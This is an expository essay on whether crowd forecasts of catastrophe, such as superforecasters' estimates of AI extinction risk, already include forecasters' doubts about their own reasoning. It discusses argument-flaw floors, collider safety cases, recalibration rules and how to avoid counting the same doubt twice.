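# Do crowd forecasts already allow for flawed reasoning? Argument-flaw floors, explicit models and human judgment

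## The argument-flaw floor and the two kinds of probability it meets

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe come from either a calculation or someone's judgment. A physicist who wants to know whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth writes down the steps by which it might, assigns numbers to them and computes an answer. This is a model-derived probability, which is valid only if the model or argument behind it is sound. A forecaster facing a question for which nobody has a trusted model reads about it, weighs the evidence and gives a number, called a holistic forecast. Debates about human extinction use both kinds of estimate because there are no past cases to count.

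In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that when a model yields a very small probability, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be far larger than that probability. Their reasoning puts a lower bound on such estimates, here called the argument-flaw floor, which is the chance that the argument is flawed times the probability of the event if it is flawed.

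A hypothetical safety report gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, were among the 169 participants and estimated long-run risks alongside a group of experts. The reasoning behind either number may be wrong, and the case for raising the report's number to allow for this is strong. Whether the superforecasters' number should also be raised depends on whether they had already allowed for their own mistakes as individuals, and whether that allowance remained after the organisers combined their forecasts.

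### The formula

Write X for the catastrophe occurring and A for the report's argument being sound. The reader wants P(X). The report contains only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe on condition that the argument holds up, and no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument from outside it. The law of total probability links the two:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

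Here ¬A means that the argument has a flaw somewhere. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that the catastrophe would still have only a one in a thousand chance of happening if there were a flaw. The first product is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than one in a billion bad luck.

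Leave out the first product, which cannot be negative, and the floor remains:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The floor does not fall as the calculated probability gets smaller. A report that proves a catastrophe impossible shows only that P(X|A) = 0, and P(X) can still be above zero.

A possible flaw need not push an estimate upwards, though. Subtracting P(X|A) from both sides of the first equation gives

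P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

so the estimate rises only if the catastrophe is more probable when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can cut either way in general. Their reply is that when P(X|A) is extremely low, practically any other value is higher.

That reply is much weaker at 0.38%. With the same two values of one in a thousand, the formula gives 0.3797%, which is very slightly lower. Raising the total substantially takes much larger values. For example, a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, with a 10% chance of extinction if it is, would put the floor at 1% and the total at about 1.3%. Somebody may well hold those values for AI, but the rise then depends on them being so high, and that needs its own defence. When the starting estimate is one in a billion, even small values are enough to raise it substantially.

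Ord and colleagues argue that a floor under every probability would not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two expected losses cancel. They also accept that people can sometimes estimate tiny probabilities correctly, as lotteries require. They then apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability in the example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

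### How often arguments fail

Risk analysts commonly separate uncertainty about the choice of model from uncertainty about the parameters in it. That division has no place for an arithmetical slip, or for a failure of the science in the background, so Ord and colleagues replace it with three parts: theory, model and calculation. An argument is sound if its theories are adequate (T), the model derived from them is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C), which gives

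P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

on the assumption that slips in calculation have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model. "Adequate" is weaker than "true". Newtonian mechanics is false, strictly speaking, but adequate for a great many purposes.

There are historical examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the theory they needed, but their model neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

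The evidence on error rates is patchier than the anecdotal evidence. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a problem. For calculation errors, they use hospital data, which show that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even with lives at stake. People who assess risks have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but their error rate is unlikely to be many orders of magnitude lower, so Ord and colleagues suggest one in a thousand per simple calculation as a reasonable guess. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British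 Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription.

These figures make a P(¬A) of one in a billion hard to believe, but they don't establish its value. Error rates in biomedicine may not carry over to particle physics. A count of mistakes also overstates the rate of mistakes that matter, because a rounding error in the third decimal place, for example, leaves most conclusions unchanged. The other factor, P(X|¬A), is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give it.

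### The collider cases

Their main application is to particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up near New York, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that, if stable, could convert the nuclei around them into strange matter, and eventually the whole planet. A 1999 safety analysis used cosmic rays, which have been colliding throughout the universe for billions of years, to estimate the risk. It estimated how many strangelets those collisions would make, assumed that magnetic fields would slow them and that forming stars would absorb them, and compared the expected destruction of stars with the observed rate of exploding stars. It put the probability of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

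Deriving the published bound took around 30 steps. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of an error in modelling or calculation, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is over a million times the bound. The probability of disaster is smaller than the probability of a mistake, but the floor exceeds the bound once P(X|¬A) is above roughly one in 1.5 million.

The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the original estimate even though the experts had missed something important.

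The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, met more setbacks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts them from a lawyer's point of view. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008.

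Two safety arguments had thus failed or lost the confidence of the people relying on them in under a decade, which suggests a P(¬A) well above one in 10,000 for arguments at this frontier. The episodes provide almost no evidence about P(X|¬A). The Earth has survived, but Tegmark and Bostrom's work on observer selection means that this evidence must be used carefully. Johnson states explicitly that none of this shows the machine to be dangerous, but he concludes that a very small calculated probability is virtually meaningless once the chance of error is much larger.

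That goes further than Ord and colleagues, who think the unknown part can shrink. If a second argument is independent of the first, both must fail before the unknown matters. Two such arguments that each fail one time in a thousand fail together one time in a million, and with P(X|¬A) left at one in a thousand, the floor drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. The 2008 analysis for the LHC takes roughly this approach. It argues first that black holes would decay. If they did not decay, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have visibly destroyed dense stars long ago. The floor drops this far only if the arguments are independent, because arguments that rely on the same piece of physics can all fail if it is wrong.

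Even so, Ord and colleagues did not consider the matter settled. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X|¬A)P(¬A), to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must still be under 0.15%, and they saw no basis for claiming that without further work.

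### How forecasters arrive at a number

Much of what researchers know about holistic forecasts comes from tournaments, in which people give probabilities on questions such as whether a treaty will be signed by a given date, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the best-known series from 2011 to 2015 and posed 100 to 150 questions a year. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, promoted the top 1% of its forecasters each year to an elite group, the first superforecasters, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

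On 20 December 2013, one participant gave a 2% chance that the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The participant explained in two sentences that time was running out and that the United States still insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, which North Korea's leader had shown no sign of accepting. The forecast rested on these two considerations and a sense of how much they mattered, not on a 30-step argument in which to look for an error.

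This seems to be typical. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 55,463 explanations of at least ten words from the tournament. The median length was 35 words. About 77% contained reasoning about causes, and 19% contained statistical reasoning, for instance from how often similar things had happened before. Less than 1% broke the problem into parts, solved each and combined the results, too few for the researchers to keep this category in their analysis. A second language model agreed with these classifications only moderately well, and forecasters may do a lot of arithmetic that they leave out of a short explanation. The questions were also about near-term geopolitics, which is very different from extinction. But if most of these forecasts came from explicit models, one would expect more signs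 of them in the explanations.

The forecasters do have a reason to include their doubts. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The 2% forecast scores 0.0004 if the talks fail to resume and 0.9604 if they do, and lower scores are better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the surest way to a good score under such a rule is to report one's best guess about the truth. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% should therefore report 5%, including any part of it that comes from her suspicion that she has misread the situation.

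This pressure is weak for very small probabilities. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the misstatement adds (p − q)² to her expected loss. Stating one in a million when the true chance is one in a thousand raises that loss by only about a millionth of a point, which no forecaster would notice. The same three researchers want participants to practise on probabilities below 1% before they attempt existential risks.

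Questions about 2100 raise a further difficulty, because forecasters won't see the outcomes in time to learn from them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, in which each team of accurate forecasters tries to predict the median forecast of another team. They argue that under suitable rules the best strategy is still to work out the most reasonable answer. They may be right, but on the face of it a forecaster paid this way should include a doubt only as far as she expects the others to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT tried out payments for predicting other people's predictions, and describes the tournament's superforecasters as having a record of accuracy over short time horizons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of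 the results, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events.

The organisers then combine the forecasts into one number. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) uses "judgmental forecasting" for the whole procedure, from eliciting predictions to combining them. The XPT's headline figures are medians, meaning the middle forecast when all are put in order. In the older tournament, a single forecast did somewhat worse than a median. Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of the 11 before it; 43% did better, 48% did worse and the rest tied. However, a median ignores how far out the extreme forecasts lie, so everyone above the middle could double their estimates without moving it.

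### What the floor was meant for

Ord and colleagues wrote about scientific reports that present an argument, and their A stands for the soundness of that argument. A reader can count the argument's steps, question its theory and check its arithmetic. A holistic forecast need not rest on such an argument. The participant who said 2% had reasons, but did not derive the number from them in the way that one can derive a bound on strangelets from a rate of exploding stars.

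The boundary between the two kinds of probability is blurred. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, points out that risk managers often have to extract their probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, so "objective" figures differ from other probabilities only in degree. A model's inputs may be hunches, and a forecaster may take a published calculation and adjust it by feel. The corrected collider estimates also mix the two kinds, because the two values of one in a thousand that turn 10⁻⁹ into 10⁻⁶ are holistic judgments about how far to trust a calculation.

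A forecaster who answers 0.4% may already have made that adjustment, in which case adding a floor would count the same doubt twice. Or she may have pictured one course of events, found it improbable and made no adjustment. The law of total probability holds either way, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether she has stated P(X) or P(X|A).

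## What a stated forecast already includes, and when a correction counts doubt twice

A forecast of 0.4% for human extinction from AI may be P(X|A), the risk if the forecaster's reasoning is sound, or P(X), which includes her doubts about that reasoning. If it is P(X), it is her all-things-considered credence, where "credence" is the philosophers' term for a degree of belief.

### Two readings of one number

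*What's this probability you're reporting?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that only the second reading has a clear meaning. It starts with a familiar exchange in which someone assigns 90% to a claim, a listener objects that this is very confident for a person who might be wrong, and the speaker replies that he was only giving the probability according to his model. The essay then considers the kinds of model he could mean.

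A deterministic model, such as a set of equations for the load on a bridge, contains no probabilities, because in the equations the bridge either stands or falls. An engineer who uses the model and calls a collapse "unlikely" is expressing doubt, from outside the model, about whether the equations cover everything relevant. A stochastic model does contain probabilities, but they describe randomness in the system, such as shocks to an economy, and people who report an "inside view" rarely mean anything so precise. They might instead be averaging over several models, but then they have to choose which models to include and how to weight them. If they choose by how much they trust each model, the average is very close to their all-things-considered credence anyway. Credences are better understood, according to the essay, because there are established theories of how to bet on them, combine them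 and revise them when somebody disagrees.

One commenter replied that the inside view can be saved by treating it as a conditional probability, so that "my inside view of E is x" means P(E | my model is correct) = x. The commenter added that even a deterministic model can yield probabilities if the speaker is unsure of its inputs. Another participant agreed but said the probabilities for those inputs would usually be ordinary credences that don't come from the model.

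The commenter's reading is coherent, and Ord and colleagues need it for safety reports. But it requires a definite account of what "correct" covers. For the 30-step argument about strangelets, it means that all 30 steps hold. The forecaster who gave 2% to a resumption of the North Korea talks had two considerations and a feeling for how much they mattered. For her, "my model is correct" could mean that both considerations were true, that nothing else was important, or that she had weighed them properly, and each meaning would give a different conditional probability. The all-things-considered reading is the better default for most holistic forecasts because it is so hard to define what "correct" would mean for them.

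This is only a default, because some people leave doubts out on purpose. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay from the effective altruism community, separates a person's "credence by my lights" from her credence all things considered, which also reflects what her peers think. It recommends publishing the first and keeping the second mostly for private use, to avoid a kind of double counting. Suppose Adam's own view is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, but Beatrice publishes 0.6 out of respect for Adam's view. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, averages the three numbers and gets 0.6, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. He would have got 0.53 if Beatrice had published her original view.

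Following this advice exactly would not remove a forecaster's doubts about her own reasoning, since she can suspect a mistake without hearing from anyone else. But forecasters can easily confuse setting aside other people's views with setting aside their own doubts, so someone asked for her "own view" may give whatever probability her argument yields. Tournament scoring gives her a reason to include those doubts, because the Brier score rewards reporting her final credence, but this incentive is very weak at probabilities this small.

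### The same doubt, twice

The effect of mixing up the two readings shows in a made-up case. A forecaster has an argument on which the risk of extinction is 0.1%. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 6% if it is. Her credence is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.095% + 0.3% = 0.395%

and she reports 0.395%. About three-quarters of that figure comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

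A reader who knows about argument-flaw floors now sees her forecast. He also thinks that reasoning of this kind has a 5% chance of being flawed, with a 6% risk if it is, so he computes

0.95 × 0.395% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.675%

They agree about how good the argument is and what would follow if it failed, yet his answer is 71% higher than hers because he put her final credence where the formula needs a conditional probability. If she had reported only the 0.1%, the same correction would have given him the right answer, 0.395%.

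Another reader could repeat the mistake by applying the correction to 0.675%, which gives 0.94%. After ten rounds, her 0.395% has become 2.6%, and further rounds bring it closer to 6%, the risk if everyone *knows* the argument to be flawed. Enough rounds would bring any forecast to about the same number, so it can't be right to apply the correction without checking what a forecast already includes.

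Real forecasters may well fall between the two extremes. Suppose the forecaster had allowed only a 2% chance of a flaw when 5% was the right figure. She would have reported 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 6% = 0.218%, which is below the correct 0.395%. Applying the full 5% correction to her forecast would give 0.507%, which is too high. To get 0.395%, the reader has to apply a correction of about 3.1%, which is the chance of a flaw she left out, given that none of the flaws she allowed for has occurred (1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.031). The reader therefore needs to know how much of her possible error her forecast doesn't already include.

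He could tell from a written explanation that stated the 0.1%, the 5% and the 6% separately, but very few tournament explanations break a problem into parts.

### Can people allow for their own mistakes?

One objection would make every forecast conditional. If people, like arguments, can't fully allow for their own failure, the forecaster's 0.395% still depends on her estimates of 5% and 6%, which might also be wrong. She could allow for that only by making further estimates, which would need the same allowance, so readers would always be entitled to add another correction.

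The first step of this objection is weak because a person, unlike an argument, can look at how similar arguments have fared and trust this one less. The regress is real, but it doesn't have the consequence the objection needs. Suppose she thinks the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, rather than exactly 5%. The first value gives a risk of 0.159% and the second gives 0.631%. Their average is 0.395%, the same as her original forecast. As long as the risk given a flaw is the same in both cases, uncertainty about the chance of a flaw changes her forecast only if it changes the *average* chance. "You might be wrong about the 5%" is therefore a reason to raise her forecast only if there is some reason to expect that 5% is too low.

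A forecaster can't list the mistakes she hasn't thought of, but she can allow for them as a group, much as an engineer adds a safety margin against failures he can't name. If one in twenty of her past analyses turned out to be badly wrong for reasons she hadn't foreseen, she has a basis for a 5% allowance. Whether people actually do this is a psychological question for experiments to settle.

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, describes how the adjustment should work. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and the reader has no other information. That probability is the internal confidence level, the one inside the argument. The external level, which is what the reader should believe, has to be much lower because the model may contain a bug or some other mistake.

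Alexander argues that a possible flaw in the model should move the estimate back towards 50%, even if a bug is just as likely to have made the incumbent's chances look too low as too high. Before seeing the model, the reader would have put those chances at about 50%, and it takes strong information to move far from there. Any flaw weakens that information. If the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, for example, the challenger's chance is about 0.5% rather than one in a billion. In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, the reader starts with a one in a billion chance that Bob wins. The possibility that the lottery is rigged doesn't change that estimate, because there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

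If a flaw sends a holistic forecast back to its starting point, the direction of the correction depends on where the forecaster started, which a reader can't tell from the number alone. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 0.4%. One may have started with a sizeable risk, because she thought machines more capable than people would be dangerous, and lowered it because of various reassurances. Possible flaws in those reassurances are a reason to go back up. The other may have started near zero, because humanity has survived every century so far, and raised his estimate because of the case for AI risk. Possible flaws in that case are a reason to go back down.

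Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives another account of how people deal with doubt when they make judgments. In sequence thinking, they make a best guess at each step of a single model and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they look at a question from several perspectives and limit the weight of each according to its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive more information or a better model.

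He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then discounts the space charity for speculative calculations, weak organisation, unfavourable expert opinion and the poor record of such projects. These discounts reduce its estimated value by a factor of 8,000, but it still comes out ahead because the initial estimate was so large. The cluster thinker treats the same calculation as an uncertain point in the space charity's favour, which can't be decisive however large the estimate is. The better-supported considerations all favour vaccines.

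If a forecaster works like this, a flaw in any one argument would affect her forecast less, since no single argument could have moved her very far. Karnofsky also notes that cluster thinking resembles successful prediction systems, which combine several models and stop any one from dominating. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver on Philip Tetlock's "foxes", who do in their own heads what a group of people who think differently would do together. But a flaw shared by all of the forecaster's perspectives would still affect her forecast.

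This is also only modest evidence that forecasts include the forecasters' doubts. GiveWell presents cluster thinking as a way to reach better decisions rather than correct beliefs, and a person can use it to choose the vaccine charity without forming any view on how likely space colonisation is. Karnofsky's distinction also differs from the one between calculation and judgment. Both of his thinkers calculate, and a forecaster who writes down no number until the end may still be following a single chain of thought.

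In one of his examples of such a chain, the economist Robin Hanson argues for signing up for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival) with ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50 to 80%. If each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, their product lies between about 0.1% and 11%. But if one of the propositions deserved only one in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked a condition that unlikely, the true figure would be tiny and his estimate would be too high. A forecaster who reaches 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps by which AI might cause extinction could also be too high if she misses a necessary step, but missing an entire route to extinction would make her estimate too low.

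### The forecast as evidence

A forecaster has to work out what she believes, while a reader has to decide what to believe given the forecast that she, or a crowd, has stated. If a crowd gives X a probability of q, the reader wants P(X | this crowd says q), which can differ from q even if every member of the crowd has carefully allowed for their own doubts.

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) sets out the problem in general form, treating a person who states probabilities as a measuring instrument. In its model, a subject states a probability q and an investigator interprets it. Behind q lies π, the probability the subject would give if she were perfectly coherent, meaning that her probabilities obeyed all the laws of probability. She has trouble putting π into words, so q is a noisy reading of it. To interpret q, the investigator needs his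 own probability for the event, p(X); his view of what the subject would believe if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, p(π|X) and p(π|¬X); and his view of how accurately she reports her beliefs, p(q|π).

From these he can go in either of two directions. The internal approach uses q to estimate π, so it ends with what the subject really thinks:

p(π|q) ∝ p(q|π) p(π)

The external approach uses q as evidence about the world and ends with the investigator's own probability for the event:

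p(X|q) ∝ p(q|X) p(X)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A reader who asks whether a forecaster has already included her doubts is taking the internal approach. To decide how worried to be about extinction, he needs the external one. The answers agree only if the investigator would have adopted π as his own probability had he known it.

The internal and external approaches can even move a forecast in opposite directions. Lindley and colleagues work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. In their numerical example, the event starts with a probability of 50%. The investigator expects the subject's real log-odds to average 1 (a probability of 73%) if the event will happen and −1 (27%) if it won't, with a standard deviation of 1 in either case. He expects her statements to miss her real log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose she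 states 18%. Under the internal approach, the investigator estimates that she really believes about 20%, because part of such a low number is probably reporting noise. The external formula with the same inputs multiplies her stated log-odds by 1.6, which gives the investigator a probability of about 8%.

His forecast is more extreme than hers because he assumes she is underconfident, meaning that the answer she leans towards is right more often than she thinks. Different assumptions can reverse the adjustment. If he expects her log-odds to average only 0.5 when the event is coming and −0.5 when it isn't, the multiplier falls to 0.8, and her 18% becomes 23%. There is no general rule for whether readers should raise or lower low forecasts, because the right adjustment depends on what forecasts this forecaster tends to give in each case.

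For most forecasts, a track record can supply that information. Lindley and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who says two-thirds on days when it rains only half the time, so anyone planning a picnic should read her two-thirds as a half. No such record exists for human extinction, so a reader has to imagine what the superforecasters would have said in 2022 if the world were heading for extinction from AI, and what they would have said if it were not. Suppose his own estimate was 1% before he saw theirs, and he thinks a median as low as 0.38% is twice as likely in a world that is safe. He should then lower his estimate to about 0.5%. But if an assumption that nearly all of them share would have led them to 0.38% in either world, their forecast gives him no evidence and he should stay at 1%.

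Lindley and colleagues discuss a complication suggested by Simon French, that the investigator's opinion of the subject might depend on the investigator's own opinion about the event. Someone already convinced that AI is very dangerous will tend to take the superforecasters' low number as a sign of poor judgment, while someone who thinks the danger is far-fetched will tend to take it as a sign of good sense.

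Even without a track record, a reader can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent. One of the three authors put the chances that another would die of heart failure at 0.33, cancer at 0.27, any other disease at 0.23 and unnatural causes at 0.12. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. A reader can check forecasts of extinction the same way, for instance by comparing the risks from separate causes with the total. Forecasts that fail this check contain a mistake, but passing it shows much less, since a set of forecasts can be consistent and all far too low.

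When a calculation and a judgment disagree, the same work offers an alternative to a floor, which is to average the two. In an example about a future energy crisis, a person directly estimates the chance of the crisis at 0.7. She also estimates its chance if some other event happens (0.5) and if it doesn't (0.8), and the chance of that event (0.5), which together imply 0.65. Lindley and colleagues weight the two answers by their precision and get 0.67, with 2.7 times the precision of the direct estimate alone. The gain in precision depends on the errors in the separate estimates being independent, and they recommend using log-odds for small probabilities. A reader who distrusts a calculation can still average it with a better estimate, as well as putting a floor under it.

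They admit to a regress of their own, because if people are so fallible, it is unclear why we should assume that the investigator is coherent. They answer that the assumption has to come in somewhere, and that it isn't unreasonable to credit people with noticing and fixing their own inconsistencies when they are in a reflective mood and have pencil and paper.

### Recalibration as a rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has turned the external approach into a rule that people can apply to their own beliefs. Her main example, in *Second Guessing* (2009), is a witness who saw a murder and is 95% confident that John did it. The witness then learns that psychologists have found eyewitnesses to be much less reliable than they think, and that confident ones tend to be overconfident. She has no new evidence about John. Should she be less confident anyway?

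Roush thinks so. In the notation used here, let n be the person's present credence in X and z the objective probability of X given that she believes it to degree n, which Roush writes with PR to keep it apart from credences. The rule is

P[X | P(X) = n and PR(X | P(X) = n) = z] = z

In words, someone who believes X to degree n, and learns that X has probability z when she believes it to that degree, should change her credence to z. Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that a person who knows the objective probability of something should believe it to that degree. Underconfident people should become more confident, overconfident people should become less confident, and people whose confidence already matches their reliability should not change it. Admitting fallibility doesn't make every view equally likely, because the size of the change depends on how far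 the person's confidence is from her reliability.

Philosophers often call views of this sort calibrationism, and the rule conflicts with a principle that many of them have found obvious. David Christensen calls it Self-Respect. Formally, it is P(X | P(X) = n) = n, which means that if a person believes X to degree n, she should believe it to that degree. Anything else looks like disapproving of one's own opinion while continuing to hold it. Christensen has misgivings about the principle, and Roush argues that two versions of it have been confused. The restricted version, that noticing one's confidence is no reason to lower it, is fine. Roush rejects the unrestricted version, under which the witness should stay 95% confident whatever she learns about witnesses.

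Others have doubted whether a person can coherently regard herself as unreliable. Egan and Elga argued that a person who knows her own beliefs reasonably well cannot rationally hold a confident opinion on a subject while thinking herself an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on that subject tend to be wrong. Roush replies that their formal treatment leaves out that reliability is a property of beliefs, so a belief about one's own reliability is a belief about one's beliefs. This dispute matters less for a crowd's forecast, because the reader is judging other people's reliability, and nobody finds it incoherent to regard others as unreliable.

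A more practical worry is that the rule seems to throw away evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* asks how the witness could be justified in discarding what she saw close up because of a statistic about other people, and finds it far from obvious what general rules should decide between the two levels of evidence. If all that mattered were how often forecasts of 0.4% come true, a forecaster who had studied AI for years and one who had guessed would have to end up with the same credence whenever both said 0.4%. Roush can answer that z should reflect everything relevant to how the person reached her judgment, so the expert and the guesser would have different values of z. That is reasonable, but each detail included in z leaves fewer past cases from which to estimate it.

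The rule also has limits. *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Roush, 2017) presents the formula as an instance of a more general principle that holds only under conditions of admissibility. Roughly, the person must not have other information about X that bypasses the objective probability. A reader who knows only that a crowd said 0.38% can set his credence by the crowd's reliability. If he has also read the forecasters' explanations and found that most of them misread the question, their past reliability no longer settles what his credence should be.

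Both difficulties are acute for extinction forecasts. The reader needs to know how reliable judgments like the superforecasters' 0.38% are, but that forecast fits several classes. It resembles their short-range political forecasts, on which they have a good record, but also long-range forecasts about new technology and forecasts of events that have never happened. The rule can be applied equally well to any of these classes and does not specify which to use.

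A reader can count a doubt twice here as well. Suppose events that a forecaster put at 1% have happened 3% of the time, and events she put at 3% have happened 5% of the time. After studying her record, she says 3% where she would once have said 1%. A reader who has the old record, but doesn't know that she has seen it, changes her 3% to 5%. Both have followed the rule, but he has applied it to a number she had already recalibrated.

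Nobody knows z for a forecast of extinction, so a reader would have to assign probabilities to several possible values. *Bayesian Re‐Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to cases where the evidence about one's reliability is itself uncertain. In the simplest version, the reader averages the possible values of z, weighting each by how likely he thinks it is. If he is 70% sure that a forecast of 0.4% is accurate and thinks there is a 30% chance that the true value is 1.5%, his estimate should be 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.5% = 0.73%.

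### A correction for the doubt left out

An average of two values like this one provides a correction that avoids double counting. Let q be the stated forecast, e the chance of an unpriced error, and r the probability of the event if there is such an error. The corrected probability is

(1 − e)q + e·r

The formula looks like the one for a flawed safety report, but e covers less than P(¬A) did because it leaves out every mistake the forecaster has already allowed for. If she has allowed for all of them, e is zero and her forecast needs no correction. If she has reported only what her argument yields, e is the whole chance that the argument is flawed, and the original correction applies. For the forecaster who allowed for a 2% chance of a flaw instead of 5%, e was about 3.1%.

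The table applies the formula to the superforecasters' 0.38% and, for contrast, to a calculated probability of one in a billion. The values of e and r are illustrations, not estimates.

| Stated probability (q) | Chance of unpriced error (e) | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1% | 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.48% | 0.88% |
| 0.38% | 5% | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.86% | 2.86% |
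| 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In the bottom two rows, as with the safety report, the original one in a billion has no visible effect on the corrected figure, which is e times r.

Correcting the 0.38% forecast could leave it almost unchanged or raise it more than sevenfold. The correction adds e(r − q), so it doubles the forecast when e equals q/(r − q). The required e is 61% if r is 1%, about 4% if r is 10%, and less than 1% if r is 50%. People who disagree about whether to raise the superforecasters' number may therefore agree about how fallible forecasters are and differ only about r, which is itself in dispute for AI.

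In the r = 0.1% column, the correction lowers the forecast. With e at 5%, it falls from 0.38% to about 0.37%. The fall is small because the forecast is already close to zero, and even if r were zero, a 5% correction would leave 0.36%. The forecast has much more room to rise. Suppose a reader thinks that, if there is an error the forecast doesn't already allow for, the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Then r is the average of the two, 5.05%, which raises the forecast to 0.61%. Uncertainty about r thus tends to raise a low forecast, provided that the high values are serious possibilities.

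The reader still has to justify his value of e. He can't take it from the error rate in scientific papers or from how often experts have been surprised, because those figures count all mistakes, including those a sensible forecaster already allows for. Raising 0.38% to 1% with an r of 10% requires an e of 6.4%, on top of whatever part of the superforecasters' own doubts was still in the median.

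## Experiments on whether people allow for errors in their own assumptions

To correct a forecast for errors that the forecasters didn't allow for, a reader needs a rough idea of how much people normally underestimate their own fallibility. Experiments can provide an estimate, because researchers can set a task for which they know both the right answer and how unsure a sensible person should be about it.

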